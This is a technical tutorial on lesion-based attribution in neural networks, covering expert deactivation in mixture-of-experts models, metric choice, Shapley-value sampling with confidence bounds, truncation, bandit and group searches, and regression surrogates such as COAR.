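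An analyst who disables an expert has to decide what fills its place. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, compared four treatments. Suppose a router gives four experts probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and selects the top two, and the analyst disables the one with 0.3. The second column below shows the resulting weights in a model that uses raw probabilities. The other columns show measured perplexity (lower is better) with half of the experts in each layer disabled. Within each model, the same experts are disabled under all four treatments.

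| Treatment | Weights in the example | DeepSeek-V2-Lite (raw probabilities) | Granite-3.1-3B (rescaled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 0.40 and 0.30 | 9.00 | 7.89 |
| Choose a replacement and recompute the probabilities | 0.57 and 0.29 | 45.20 | 44.26 |
| Leave the place empty ("freezing") | 0.40 | 17.21 | 112.63 |
| Leave it empty and rescale the rest to 1 | 1.00 | 258,621.64 | 73.98 |
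| Choose a replacement but keep the original probabilities | 0.40 and 0.20 | 16.64 | 10,301.60 |

The expert weights cause both collapses. DeepSeek-V2-Lite was trained with expert weights that add up to less than 1, so rescaling them to 1 makes the experts' output too large relative to the signal that bypasses them. Granite was trained with weights that add up to 1, so using raw probabilities makes its experts' output too small. In all five models that Cheng and colleagues tested, the worst treatment was the one that broke the model's own weighting rule. An analyst who used that treatment would credit the experts with preventing a collapse that the scaling caused.

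Freezing and replacement are both consistent with the training rule. Freezing subtracts exactly the disabled expert's weighted output from the layer, so it suits an analysis of what the expert contributes. Replacement is closer to what happens when an engineer deletes the expert to save memory, and it makes an expert's marginal contribution depend on whether the next-ranked expert is intact. Dixit and colleagues excluded the expert's contribution from the computation, which corresponds most closely to freezing.

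Heavy lesions also need a rule for layers left with fewer experts than the router selects. Mixtral has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, and disabling experts in random order will sometimes leave a layer with one or none. In that case, *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (2026) lowers the number that the router selects to the number that survive. Checking that the lesion worked is also worthwhile. *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026) counts how often the router still selects a disabled expert, and requires the count to be zero before interpreting any result.

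### The objection that lesioned networks are unnatural

A lesioned network runs on activations it never encountered in training, so its behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that a combination of activations can be unnatural even when every inserted value is natural. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie in the disc. Combining the first neuron's value from the first point with the second neuron's value from the second gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. With $n$ neurons and a ball instead of a disc, the same construction gives a point $r\sqrt{n}$ from the centre, so the activations can land further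 outside the natural range as the analyst replaces more units.

This affects Shapley values more than single lesions. When units are restored in random order, on average about half of the others are still lesioned as a given unit returns. Shah and colleagues, who fitted a predictive model instead, lesioned only 5% or 10% of the units at a time, because heavier lesions lowered accuracy and made the outputs less like those of the intact model. At 15%, their ResNets lost much of their accuracy, but their vision transformer did not.

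Grant and colleagues call unnatural activations harmless if their difference from natural ones does not affect later layers, and "pernicious" if they switch on pathways that the model never normally uses. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could tell these cases apart. They planted hidden pathways that stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt in four language models, then altered the models' activations about 1.4 million times. Some alterations produced the expected answer only through a planted pathway. The distance between the altered activation and its nearest natural neighbours did not identify these alterations, and on a pronoun task it performed worse than chance in every model.

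Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful alterations in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models relied on individual neurons operating outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task when they deliberately excluded the genuine mechanism from the search. These figures are only partly reassuring for multi-unit lesioning, because each alteration changed the model at one place, while a Shapley analysis disturbs many places at once.

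Shah and colleagues reply to the objection by narrowing their claim. They write that lesioning a component shifts the activations in a systematic way rather than removing the component from the network, and that their method aims only to predict the effect of that shift. This is enough for an engineer who intends to carry out the same lesions, for example to correct a model's errors, but not for someone who wants to say what a head does in normal operation. That claim needs agreement between several kinds of lesion, or a control that disturbs the network equally. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) provides such a control. Its interventions shifted activations by similar amounts at two neighbouring positions in the text, but only those at one position markedly changed the model's stated confidence, so general disruption cannot explain the effect.

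### Accuracy, loss or margin

Accuracy is easy to interpret, but it changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. Loss and the logit margin respond to smaller effects. Shah and colleagues used the margin, which is positive exactly when the classifier is right.

Suppose a classifier's margin on an image is −1.5 with three units lesioned, and restoring each unit adds 1. If the score is the margin, each unit contributes 1 whatever the order in which they are restored. If the score is accuracy, only the second unit restored contributes, because it raises the margin from −0.5 to 0.5 and makes the answer correct. Each unit then has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the units seem to interact even though their effects on the margin are additive.

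The first unit's zero is an example of the *floor effect*, in which a heavily lesioned network scores zero whichever unit the analyst restores. Large networks reach the floor quickly. If a behaviour needs ten particular units, a random half of the network contains all ten only about once in a thousand times. Nearly all the credit comes from lesion sets that leave most of the network intact, and the other runs provide almost no information. Ghorbani and Zou therefore save computation by skipping runs once performance falls below a threshold.

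Treatments that all reduce one score to its floor can still differ on another. Cheng and colleagues disabled half of the experts in the language model OLMoE. With every treatment they tested, the model was close to chance on a multiple-choice knowledge test and solved no mathematics problems under strict marking, but its perplexity ranged from 233 to 16,073 across the treatments.

Scores without a floor, such as the margin, have the opposite problem because they keep changing after the output has become nonsense, and the Shapley average counts those changes in full. Perplexity is especially vulnerable because it grows exponentially with the average loss per token, so a few disastrous lesion sets can dominate the average. The loss itself, which is the logarithm of perplexity, is safer. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's perplexities of 17.21 and 258,622 correspond to losses of 2.8 and 12.5. Saving the network's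 raw outputs lets an analyst compute accuracy, loss and margin from the same runs and check whether the ranking depends on the score.

The floor can also be above zero. In one test with zeroing, *Matryoshka attribution* found that the accuracy-type score fell only to about 0.5, so the paper rescaled its summary measure to remove the contribution of chance. *MIB* corrects for this more generally by subtracting the fully lesioned model's score from each score and dividing the result by the difference between the intact and fully lesioned models' scores. This gives 0 for the fully lesioned model and 1 for the intact one.

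Some behaviours need their own score. Dixit and colleagues scored Mixtral's arithmetic by counting the single-digit edits needed to correct its answer. If the right answer is 5,381,204, then 5,381,294 and 6,381,204 are each one edit away, but the second has a squared error more than a hundred million times larger than the first.

A single overall score can also hide opposing effects. Dixit and colleagues scored their digit classifier on each digit separately and found that, in networks trained without a penalty on large weights, some neurons helped with certain digits and harmed others. These contributions partly cancel in overall accuracy.

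### Shapley Modes and the face generator

An image generator has no right answer to score, and its output is thousands of pixel values. Dixit and colleagues treat every one of these values as a separate score. They call the resulting map of a unit's contributions a *Shapley Mode*:

$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\bigl[V(S_i(R) \cup \{i\}) - V(S_i(R))\bigr]$$

$V(S)$ is now the whole output when the units in $S$ are intact, $R$ runs over all orders of restoration, and $S_i(R)$ is the set of units that return before unit $i$. The subtraction and averaging take place separately at each pixel, so the map has the same shape as the output. The maps of all the units add up to the intact network's image minus the fully lesioned network's image. The maps need more storage than a single score but no more runs. A positive value at a pixel means that the unit makes the pixel brighter on average, not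 necessarily that it improves the image.

Dixit and colleagues applied this to a face-generating network with 1,987 filters in six layers, which they had trained on photographs of celebrities. They zeroed filters in many combinations and estimated each filter's contribution to every pixel of 32 generated faces. Filters in the first layer contributed to large facial features, and those in later layers to edges and textures. The last layer's three filters produced red, green and blue. Image classifiers usually work in the opposite order, from edges to objects.

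They then grouped the filters by their maps. Standard clustering methods failed on data with so many dimensions, so they calculated the correlation between every pair of maps and used its absolute value as the strength of the link between the two filters. They divided the filters into clusters with the Louvain algorithm, which finds densely linked groups in a network. Because the links ignore the sign of the correlation, two filters with opposite effects on the same pixels can end up in the same cluster.

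Lesioning one cluster turned brown hair blond, and lesioning another turned blond hair brown. Lesioning a third changed a smile with visible teeth to one with closed lips, and the face still looked realistic. Lesioning the clusters for both eyes and teeth also closed the lips, but left a strange dark shape around the eyes.

Dixit and colleagues suggest that the remaining filters can supply another hair colour or a closed mouth, but have no simple alternative to eyes. They attribute the realistic results to the generator's training, which rewarded it for fooling a second network trained to detect fakes. They did not test this explanation, and they present the lesions as example faces, without counts or a comparison with random clusters of the same size. The examples show that the clusters affect recognisable features, and that the maps indicate where a filter changes the picture but not what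 will appear there once its whole cluster is removed.

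## Estimating Shapley values by sampling lesion sets

The exact Shapley value averages a unit's marginal contributions over all $n!$ orders of the units. With more than about twenty units this takes too many runs, so analysts average over a random sample of orders, much as a pollster questions a random sample of voters. The procedure has five steps:

1. Shuffle the units into a random order, giving every order the same chance.
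2. Score the intact network.
3. Lesion the first unit in the order and score the network again. The fall in score is this unit's marginal contribution to the units that are still intact.
4. Keep that lesion in place, lesion the next unit, and record the further fall. Carry on to the end of the order.
5. Repeat with fresh orders, then average each unit's recorded contributions.

For $m$ orders, the estimate is

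$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\bigl[v(S_{ik} \cup \{i\}) - v(S_{ik})\bigr]$$

where $S_{ik}$ is the set of units still intact just after the lesion of unit $i$ in order $k$. Lesioning in one order passes through the same intact sets as restoring in the reverse order, so the average over all orders is the same either way. Starting from the intact network lets the analyst stop as soon as the network no longer works.

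Four random orders for the three-unit example might give these results:

| Lesion order | Score after each lesion | Unit that gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 1, 0, 0 | C |
| B, A, C | 1, 0, 0 | A |
| C, B, A | 0, 0, 0 | C |
| A, B, C | 1, 0, 0 | B |

The estimates are 1/4 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/2 for C, while the exact values are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. The estimates still add up to exactly 1, because the changes along any one order always add up to the full difference in score. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the sample is large enough.

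The estimate is unbiased because every order is equally likely to be drawn, so a unit's expected contribution in one random order is its average contribution over all orders, which is the definition of its Shapley value. The estimate stays unbiased when the scores are noisy, provided the noise averages to zero. Ghorbani and Zou scored each order on a random batch of 128 images out of 25,000. Accuracy is an average over images, so by additivity the Shapley values from random batches average to the values for the whole set. This does not hold for perplexity.

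The intact and fully lesioned scores are the same for every order, so an order of $n$ units needs only $n-1$ new runs. Some lesion sets also recur, and storing their scores avoids rerunning them. In a small network, sampling soon covers every lesion set. Ten units have only 1,024, so it makes more sense to run them all than to sample a thousand orders.

### How many orders are enough

Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee that requires no knowledge of the network. It limits how far the average of independent, bounded measurements is likely to fall from its expected value. If all the measurements lie between $a$ and $b$, then

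$$P\bigl(|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \ge \varepsilon\bigr) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2m\varepsilon^2}{(b-a)^2}\right)$$

Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so a marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1. Then $b-a = 2$, and the right-hand side becomes $2\exp(-m\varepsilon^2/2)$. This is the chance of a large error for one unit. The chance that at least one of $n$ units has a large error is at most $n$ times as great. To keep it below $\delta$, the analyst needs

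$$2n\exp\!\left(-\frac{m\varepsilon^2}{2}\right) \le \delta, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m \ge \frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Contributions of different units within one order depend on each other, but the argument only involves adding probabilities, which does not require independence between units.

For 256 units, an error of at most 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives 7,388 orders, or about 1.9 million runs. The number of units has little effect on the number of orders, because it appears only inside the logarithm. For the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, the same guarantee takes 10,754 orders, though each order is 67 times as long. The permitted error has a much larger effect, since halving it quadruples the number of orders.

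An error of 0.05 is also large compared with most units' values. If 256 units share a score of 1, their average value is about 0.004. Guaranteeing an error below half that average would take 4.6 million orders.

The guarantee requires so many orders because it allows for a unit whose contribution jumps between −1 and 1. Most units do little in most orders, so their averages settle much sooner. The standard error of an estimate is $\sigma_i/\sqrt{m}$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the unit's contributions across orders. If lesions never raise the score, every contribution lies between 0 and 1, so its square is no larger than the contribution, and the variance is at most $\phi_i(1-\phi_i)$. For a unit with a value of 1/256, the standard deviation is at most about 0.062. A thousand orders then give a standard error of at most 0.002, whereas Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only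 an error below 0.14.

Even this smaller error is half the unit's value. Under the same assumption, the standard error for an average unit is at most about $\sqrt{n/m}$ times its value, so reducing it to a tenth of the value takes up to 100 orders per unit. Ofir-Geva, Meilijson and colleagues write in *Use of multi-perturbation Shapley analysis in lesion studies of functional networks* that the variance of the estimate hardly depends on the number of units, but also that results are hard to reproduce when there are many units. What helps to reconcile these statements is that the absolute error stays about the same as a network grows while the values shrink, so the error reorders more of the ranking.

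### Confidence intervals

An analyst can estimate $\sigma_i$ from the recorded contributions. If $s_i$ is their sample standard deviation, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat\phi_i \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_i}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Suppose unit A in the toy network gets the credit in 100 of 600 orders. Its estimated Shapley value is 0.167, $s_i$ is 0.373 and the standard error is 0.015, so the 95% interval runs from 0.137 to 0.197. With 256 units, about 13 such intervals will miss the true value. Replacing 1.96 with 3.7 widens the intervals enough to give a 95% chance that all 256 contain their true values.

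To compare two units, the analyst should subtract their contributions within each order and calculate an interval for the difference. A and B never both get the credit in the same order, so their contributions are negatively correlated. The variance of their difference is 0.33 per order, while adding their separate variances, as if the contributions were independent, gives 0.28.

These intervals are unreliable for units that have a large effect in only a small fraction of orders. Suppose the toy network had 31 interchangeable detectors instead of two. A given detector gets the credit only when all the other detectors fail before it and C fails last, which happens in one order out of 992. A random sample of a thousand orders has a 36% chance of including no such order. The estimate, the standard deviation and the width of the interval would then all be zero, although the detector's true value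 is not.

Ghorbani and Zou used an interval that guards against this, the *empirical Bernstein bound*:

$$|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)\,s_i^2}{m}} + \frac{7R\ln(2/\delta)}{3(m-1)}$$

$R$ is the width of the range in which the contributions can lie. The first term shrinks with the observed variance, as in the ordinary interval. The second does not depend on the variance, so the interval has some width even if lesioning the unit has had no effect so far. With a thousand orders, $\delta = 0.05$ and $R = 1$, the second term is 0.009. Ghorbani and Zou set $R$ to 1 because no lesion can change accuracy by more than 100 percentage points. But if a lesion can either raise or lower accuracy by that much, the range has a width of 2 and the second term doubles.

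A simpler check is to run more orders and see whether the values change. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* used 1,000 orders for each target region in simulated brains and compared the values with those from 10,000 orders. The correlation was 1. A few large values can dominate a correlation, so an analyst who wants to rank units with small values should also compare the rankings from two halves of the sampled orders.

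Sampling more orders cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test items. Toba, Malherbe and colleagues (2025) addressed the corresponding uncertainty from the choice of patients in *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke*, a study of 272 patients. They drew 1,000 new samples of patients from the original group, with replacement, and repeated the analysis with 1,000 orders on each. The spread of the results indicates how much the values depend on which patients took part. The same method needs no extra runs of a neural network if the analyst saves the score of every lesion set on every test item, because resampling the items then only requires averaging the saved scores again.

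### Pairing each order with its reverse

Following every random order with its reverse can reduce the variance. A unit lesioned early in one order is lesioned late in the other, so the pair measures its effect both with most of the network intact and with most of it lesioned. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) analyse this kind of paired sampling in *Shapley Values*.

Pairing is especially effective when units interact only two at a time. The score then has the form

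$$v(S) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in S} a_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} w_{ij}$$

where $a_i$ is the effect of unit $i$ alone and $w_{ij}$ is what units $i$ and $j$ add together. In any order, the contribution of unit $i$ is $a_i$ plus the terms $w_{ij}$ for the units that are still intact. In the reverse order, exactly the other units are intact. The average of the two contributions is therefore

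$$a_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \ne i} w_{ij}$$

whichever order the analyst started from. This is the Shapley value, so a single pair of orders gives the exact answer for every unit. For 256 units, that takes about 510 runs.

Real networks also have interactions among three or more units, as does the toy network, where the value of A depends on both B and C. For the same number of runs, pairing still halves the variance of C's estimate in the toy network and reduces that of A and B by a fifth. The two orders in a pair are not independent, so the analyst should average each pair and calculate the interval from those averages.

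### Scaling MSA to a hundred elements

*Predicted MSA* uses a surrogate model to predict the scores of lesion sets that the analyst has not tested. *Estimated MSA* samples random orders of the units and needs scores only for the lesion sets that occur in them. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* presented scalable variants in 2006 and tested them on simulated foraging agents whose controllers had up to 100 elements.

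In *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*, a companion study from the same group, Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin evolved agents that lived on a grid containing food and poison. To eat, an agent had to stand still on the food for an exact number of steps, so its network had to count. Each network had ten neurons and 100 connections among them. The researchers could run all 1,024 lesion sets for the neurons, but the connections have about $10^{30}$, so they used estimated MSA for the connections. Their lesion randomised when a neuron fired but preserved how often, which removes the neuron's information without silencing it.

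Researchers who study stroke patients cannot choose the lesion sets. The random orders include combinations of lesions that no patient has, so estimated MSA also needs a predictor here. In *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016) used data from 148 stroke patients and divided each side of the brain into eight regions. Each side has 256 possible lesion sets, but only 77 patients had damage on the left and 72 on the right. They predicted the missing scores and compared the Shapley values from all 256 sets with those from 100 random orders. The rank correlations were 0.98 on the left and 0.95 on the right.

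This agreement is weaker evidence for sampling than it looks, because a hundred random orders of eight units pass through about 220 of the 256 sets on average, so the two calculations used largely the same scores. The predictor mattered much more. Zavaglia and colleagues trained it either on the percentage of each region that was damaged or on a label of "lesioned" or "intact". When the type of predictor was the same, the rankings from these two kinds of training data had correlations of only −0.21 and −0.05. Sampling more orders cannot correct errors in the predictions, because every order uses the same ones. In an artificial neural network, the analyst can test any lesion set directly and needs a predictor only to save computation.

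Toba and colleagues used estimated MSA with 150 brain regions and one unit for the rest of the brain. They repeated the analysis on progressively smaller sets of regions until they reached the smallest set for which the rest of the brain made no significant contribution. The regions that remained were mainly pathways carrying movement signals, such as the corticospinal tract. This narrowing makes the results easier to read, but it changes the units between rounds. A unit's Shapley value depends on how the analyst divides up everything else, so the values from the last round, which are shared among the remaining regions and the rest of the brain, may differ from those from the first.

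### The experts of Mixtral-8x7B

The same method works on a large language model if the units are large enough. Dixit and colleagues sampled 1,000 random orders of Mixtral's 256 experts and scored the model on nine subtasks. The run took just under nine days on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. A thousand orders contain at most 255,000 new lesion sets, so each set took about three seconds on average to score on all nine subtasks.

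Two choices made this practical. The researchers stored the model's weights at 4 bits each instead of the usual 16, which let the whole model fit in the memory of one processor. They also scored every lesion set on all the subtasks, so adding a subtask required more test questions but no new orders. The values were estimated on the compressed model, so an engineer who intends to remove experts from the 16-bit version should repeat at least the most important lesions on that version.

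The early-layer expert whose removal alone cut average accuracy by 16% dominated the results. The paper places it in the "first layer", but numbers the layers from zero, so this is the layer after the input layer. The analysis also identified experts that mattered for particular languages. Finding these required scoring the subtasks separately, because an expert that serves one language has only a small effect on an average over nine subtasks.

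A thousand sampled orders are enough to establish an effect as large as the dominant expert's, but they give a less reliable ranking of the many experts with small values. For 256 units, the worst-case error is 0.14 on a scale where the intact model scores 1. Even under the more favourable assumption above, the standard error for an average expert could be half its value. Each expert's confidence interval is the best guide to how far down the ranking can be trusted.

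A dominant unit also affects the values of the others. It fails before any given expert in half of the orders, and that expert's contribution in those orders may be small if the network does badly without the dominant unit. In the toy network, A and B have values of 1/6 each when C can fail, but 1/2 each if the analyst keeps C intact. An analyst who already knows about a dominant unit can keep it intact and use the runs to distinguish the rest. But the resulting values measure something different, which is how the other units share the score when the dominant one is always working.

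### Stopping once the network has failed

Large networks often stop working after losing a small fraction of their units. Ghorbani and Zou lesioned filters in 100 random orders and found that Inception-v3 failed after losing about 10% of its filters. They had also trained SqueezeNet, a smaller classifier with 2,976 filters, to identify gender from photographs of faces, and it failed after losing about 20%. Nearly all the remaining runs in each order would have measured differences between broken networks.

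*Early truncation* skips those runs. Once the score falls below a threshold, the analyst stops working through the order and records a contribution of zero for every unit not yet lesioned. For SqueezeNet, the threshold was 60% accuracy, roughly the accuracy of always guessing the more common gender. For Inception-v3, the paper gives the threshold as 20% in one place and 10% in another. Truncation made the calculation about ten times faster, because more than 90% of the filters in an order needed no run.

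Truncation introduces a bias that sampling more orders does not remove. The recorded contributions in a truncated order add up to the intact score minus the score at which the analyst stopped. If Inception-v3 starts at 74% accuracy and the analyst stops just below 20%, nearly 20 percentage points are assigned to no filter. A threshold of 10% halves that missing amount but takes more runs. The analyst can measure it by comparing the sum of the values with the difference between the intact and fully lesioned scores.

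Truncation usually still credits backup units, because a backup earns its credit before the score crosses the threshold, when the units it replaces have failed and it keeps the network working. Truncation misses recoveries, as in the Space Invaders network, where one lesion froze play and a second restored it. An analyst who expects units to oppose each other can run a few orders to the end to check whether the score rises again after crossing the threshold.

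Ofir-Geva and colleagues propose a different cut-off. They score every lesion set with up to a fixed number of lesions, called the depth, and ignore contributions to more heavily damaged networks. This involves no randomness, so two analysts would get identical values. However, the number of runs rises steeply with depth. For 256 units, a depth of two takes 32,897 runs and a depth of three takes about 2.8 million.

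Their formula also divides the unexplained part of the score equally among all the units. With a depth of one, it gives 2/9 to each detector in the toy network and 5/9 to C. These are closer to the Shapley values than the single-lesion effects of 0, 0 and 1, but the detectors' shares come entirely from the equal division, so a unit that did nothing would receive as much as A. The method suits a system of about a dozen brain regions, where a few lesions already cause severe damage. A network like Inception-v3 can lose hundreds of filters before it fails, so a depth of two or three would leave most of the score to be divided equally.

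### Spending runs on the units that matter

Many analyses need only a list of the most important units. Permutation sampling is wasteful here because it keeps measuring units after it is clear that they do not belong on the list. Ghorbani and Zou treated the task as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler choosing which slot machine to play next. Their algorithm keeps a confidence interval for every filter and concentrates its measurements on those whose place on the list is still uncertain.

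Suppose the analyst wants the top 100 filters, and the hundredth-largest estimate is currently 0.004. The algorithm stops measuring a filter whose interval runs from 0.006 to 0.010, because it almost certainly belongs on the list. It also stops measuring one whose interval runs from −0.001 to 0.002, which almost certainly does not belong. It keeps measuring a filter whose interval runs from 0.003 to 0.006, which contains 0.004. The algorithm finishes when no interval contains the hundredth-largest estimate, apart from a small tolerance.

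On SqueezeNet, ordinary sampling took around 100,000 measurements per filter. The bandit algorithm took 8.7% as many on average, and fewer than 10,000 for most filters. Only a small group of filters close to the cut-off needed many more. The algorithm is not designed to estimate every value accurately, but its values were still close to those from ordinary sampling, with a rank correlation of 0.988.

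The figure of 100,000 depends heavily on the choice of interval. Ghorbani and Zou set the tolerance to 0.0001. At $\delta = 0.05$, the second term of the empirical Bernstein bound takes about 86,000 measurements to fall to that level, even for a filter whose contribution never varies. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that the bound seems pessimistic. The tenfold saving is therefore measured against a very cautious stopping rule, and an analyst who would have stopped ordinary sampling earlier should expect to save less.

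The number of runs needed per measurement can also rise. When ordinary sampling goes through a whole order, each run provides the "after" score for one unit and the "before" score for the next, so each measurement takes about one run. Measuring a single unit on its own takes two, so the number of runs per measurement can double once the uncertain filters are few and scattered.

Ghorbani and Zou combined truncation with the bandit algorithm to analyse all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3. They ran 3,000 orders, most of which ended before 1,500 filters had been removed, in 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 cores each. That implies at most about 4.5 million scored networks, although the paper reports ten times as many. With this many filters and so few orders, the standard error of an average filter's estimated value could be more than twice the value itself. The method works because a few filters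 have values far above the average, which Ghorbani and Zou confirmed by removing them.

Unlike ordinary sampling, the bandit algorithm measures different filters in different numbers of orders, so its values need not add up to the total score. Filters also tend to enter the top list partly through luck, which makes their estimates slightly too high on average. To report the shares of the top filters, an analyst can sample a new set of orders in the ordinary way after the search and use only those.

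### Searching by groups

If only a handful of units matter, testing units in groups can find them in fewer runs than testing each one separately. Medical laboratories do the same when they pool blood samples and retest individuals only if the pool is positive. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a paper mainly about correcting gradient estimates, describes three such searches. The paper replaces activations with those from another prompt, but the searches work with any lesion.

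*Subsampling* lesions a random set of units in each run. For each unit, the analyst subtracts the average score of the runs with it lesioned from the average score of the runs with it intact. If each unit has a 50% chance of being in the lesion set, the expected difference is the Banzhaf value, which weights all intact sets equally. Lesioning fewer units at a time brings the result closer to the single-lesion effects. Each run provides information about every unit, while one step of a random order measures only one. But the effects of all the other units act as noise, so subsampling needs many runs to detect a small effect.

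*Blocks* divides the units into fixed groups and lesions each group as a whole. The analyst then tests individual units, starting with the group that had the largest effect. With 256 units in 16 groups of 16, the first stage takes 16 runs. If three groups have large effects, testing their members takes another 48, for a total of 64 runs instead of 256. Larger groups reduce the number of runs in the first stage but increase it in the second. If $h$ of the $n$ units are important and fall into separate groups, the best group size is about $\sqrt{n/h}$, and the total is about $2\sqrt{nh}$ runs. Finding ten important filters among 17,216 would take about 830 runs.

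The *hierarchical* search divides the groups repeatedly. To find a single important unit among 256, the analyst lesions each half of the network, then each half of the half that mattered, and so on for eight rounds of two runs each. With several important units, the search has to follow several branches, so its advantage shrinks.

All three searches are most reliable when the units' effects add up. If detectors A and B fall into different groups and C is in a third, lesioning either detector's group leaves the score at 1, so the search discards both. If A and B are in the same group, lesioning it lowers the score to 0, but lesioning each one alone then has no effect. Units with opposing effects can also cancel out within a group, as the self-loop and its excitatory input would in the Space Invaders network. Repeating the search with a different random grouping gives another chance to find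 such units.

The searches therefore work best as a first stage. Once an analyst has narrowed the candidates to 32 units, for example, sampling 1,000 random orders of them takes about 31,000 runs, compared with 255,000 for all 256 units. The other 224 units stay intact in every run, so the Shapley values add up only to the drop in score from lesioning all 32 candidates. A candidate with a backup among those 224 will appear unimportant, because the analyst never lesions the backup.

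## Fitting a model that predicts the effect of any lesion set

Sampling random orders uses only part of the information in each score, because each score contributes to the estimates for just two units. To use the rest, an analyst can lesion random sets of units and fit a surrogate model that predicts the score from the set lesioned. If the surrogate is linear, with one coefficient per unit, the coefficients are the attributions.

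Kaufman and colleagues used a surrogate only to fill in the missing scores in their worm data. Here the surrogate is the result. It predicts the effect of every possible lesion set, so the analyst can check it against runs that were not used to fit it.

### Functional contribution analysis

Functional contribution analysis, which Aharonov-Barki and colleagues published in 2003, chooses the contributions that best predict the results of multiple lesions. Its forerunner, in *Who Does What?*, shows how the fit works. It looks for contributions $c_i$ and a curve $f$ that minimise the average squared error over all lesion sets:

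$$E = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S}\Bigl[f\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S} c_i\Bigr) - v(S)\Bigr]^2$$

Here $v(S)$ is the score as a fraction of the intact network's score, and the absolute values of the contributions add up to 1. The curve $f$ must be smooth and never decrease, but it need not be straight, so losing two units can do more or less damage than the sum of their separate effects. In practice the average covers only the lesion sets the analyst has run. The algorithm starts with random contributions and fits the best non-decreasing curve to the scores. It then holds the curve fixed and adjusts the contributions, and repeats both steps until the error stops falling.

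Aharonov-Barki and colleagues tested this on a ten-neuron network they built with backups and feedback. They fitted the model to 64 of the 1,024 lesion sets. On a test set of 230, its predictions correlated with the measured scores at 0.9978. Lesioning one neuron at a time did not reveal the importance of three neurons that back each other up. Correlating each neuron's activity with performance gave a high value to a neuron that made no real difference.

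The curve lets the method represent some backups exactly. In the three-unit example, contributions of 1/4 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/2 for C reproduce all eight scores if $f$ rises from 0 to 1 between 1/2 and 3/4. Contributions of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, or of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, also reproduce them with different curves, so perfect prediction does not determine how much credit C should get. The axioms behind the Shapley values, which Keinan and colleagues adopted a year later, allow only one answer.

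Some networks cannot be fitted by any curve of this kind. Suppose a network needs at least one of A and B, and at least one of C and D. The intact sets {A, C} and {B, D} score 1, while {A, B} and {C, D} score 0. Since $f$ never decreases, each working set must have a larger sum of contributions than each failing set. That is impossible, because the two working sets together contain the same four units as the two failing sets, so their contributions add up to the same total.

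### COAR

COAR (component attribution via regression), the method of Shah and colleagues, drops the curve and fits a plain sum, which makes the calculation feasible for tens of thousands of units. It explains the model's output on one input at a time, such as a single image. The analyst first chooses what fraction of the units to lesion in each run, then draws random lesion sets of exactly that size and records the margin for each. The attributions are the coefficients $w_i$ that solve an ordinary linear regression:

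$$\min_{b,\,w}\;\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Bigl(b+\sum_{i\in S_k} w_i - v(S_k)\Bigr)^2$$

Here $S_k$ is the intact set in run $k$, $m$ is the number of runs, and $b$ is a constant. To predict the margin for a new lesion set, the analyst sums the coefficients of the intact units and adds $b$. Each coefficient is therefore the predicted fall in the margin when the analyst also lesions that unit.

| Model | Units | Lesioned in each run | Lesion sets | Lesion sets per unit |
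|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 | 21.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 | 4.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 | 64,512 | 2.5% | 200,000 | 3.1 |
| Phi-2 | 55,552 | 2.5% | 100,000 | 1.8 |

For ResNet-50, the same 100,000 runs would be enough for only four random orders. Every image needs its own regression, but all the regressions can use the same lesion sets. If they do, averaging the coefficients over images gives the coefficients for the average margin, so the analyst can study single predictions and overall behaviour with the same runs.

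To test the fit, Shah and colleagues drew new lesion sets and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured margins for each image. On ResNet-50 with 5% of the filters lesioned, the average correlation was 0.65 for COAR and 0.34 for adding up single-lesion effects. COAR therefore accounts for about 42% of the variation between lesion sets (the square of the correlation), and adding up single-lesion effects accounts for about 12%.

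A likely reason COAR did better than single lesions is that a 5% lesion set disables 1,136 filters at once. Single-lesion effects describe what each filter does in an intact network, which can be quite different from what it does in one with that much damage. COAR also had more runs, but this does not explain the gap. It still did better on ResNet-50 when its lesion sets were cut to a fifth, or 20,000, which is fewer than the 22,720 runs needed to lesion each filter alone. With fewer runs than coefficients, plain least squares has no unique solution, so the fit also needs a rule for choosing among the solutions, such as a preference for small or few coefficients.

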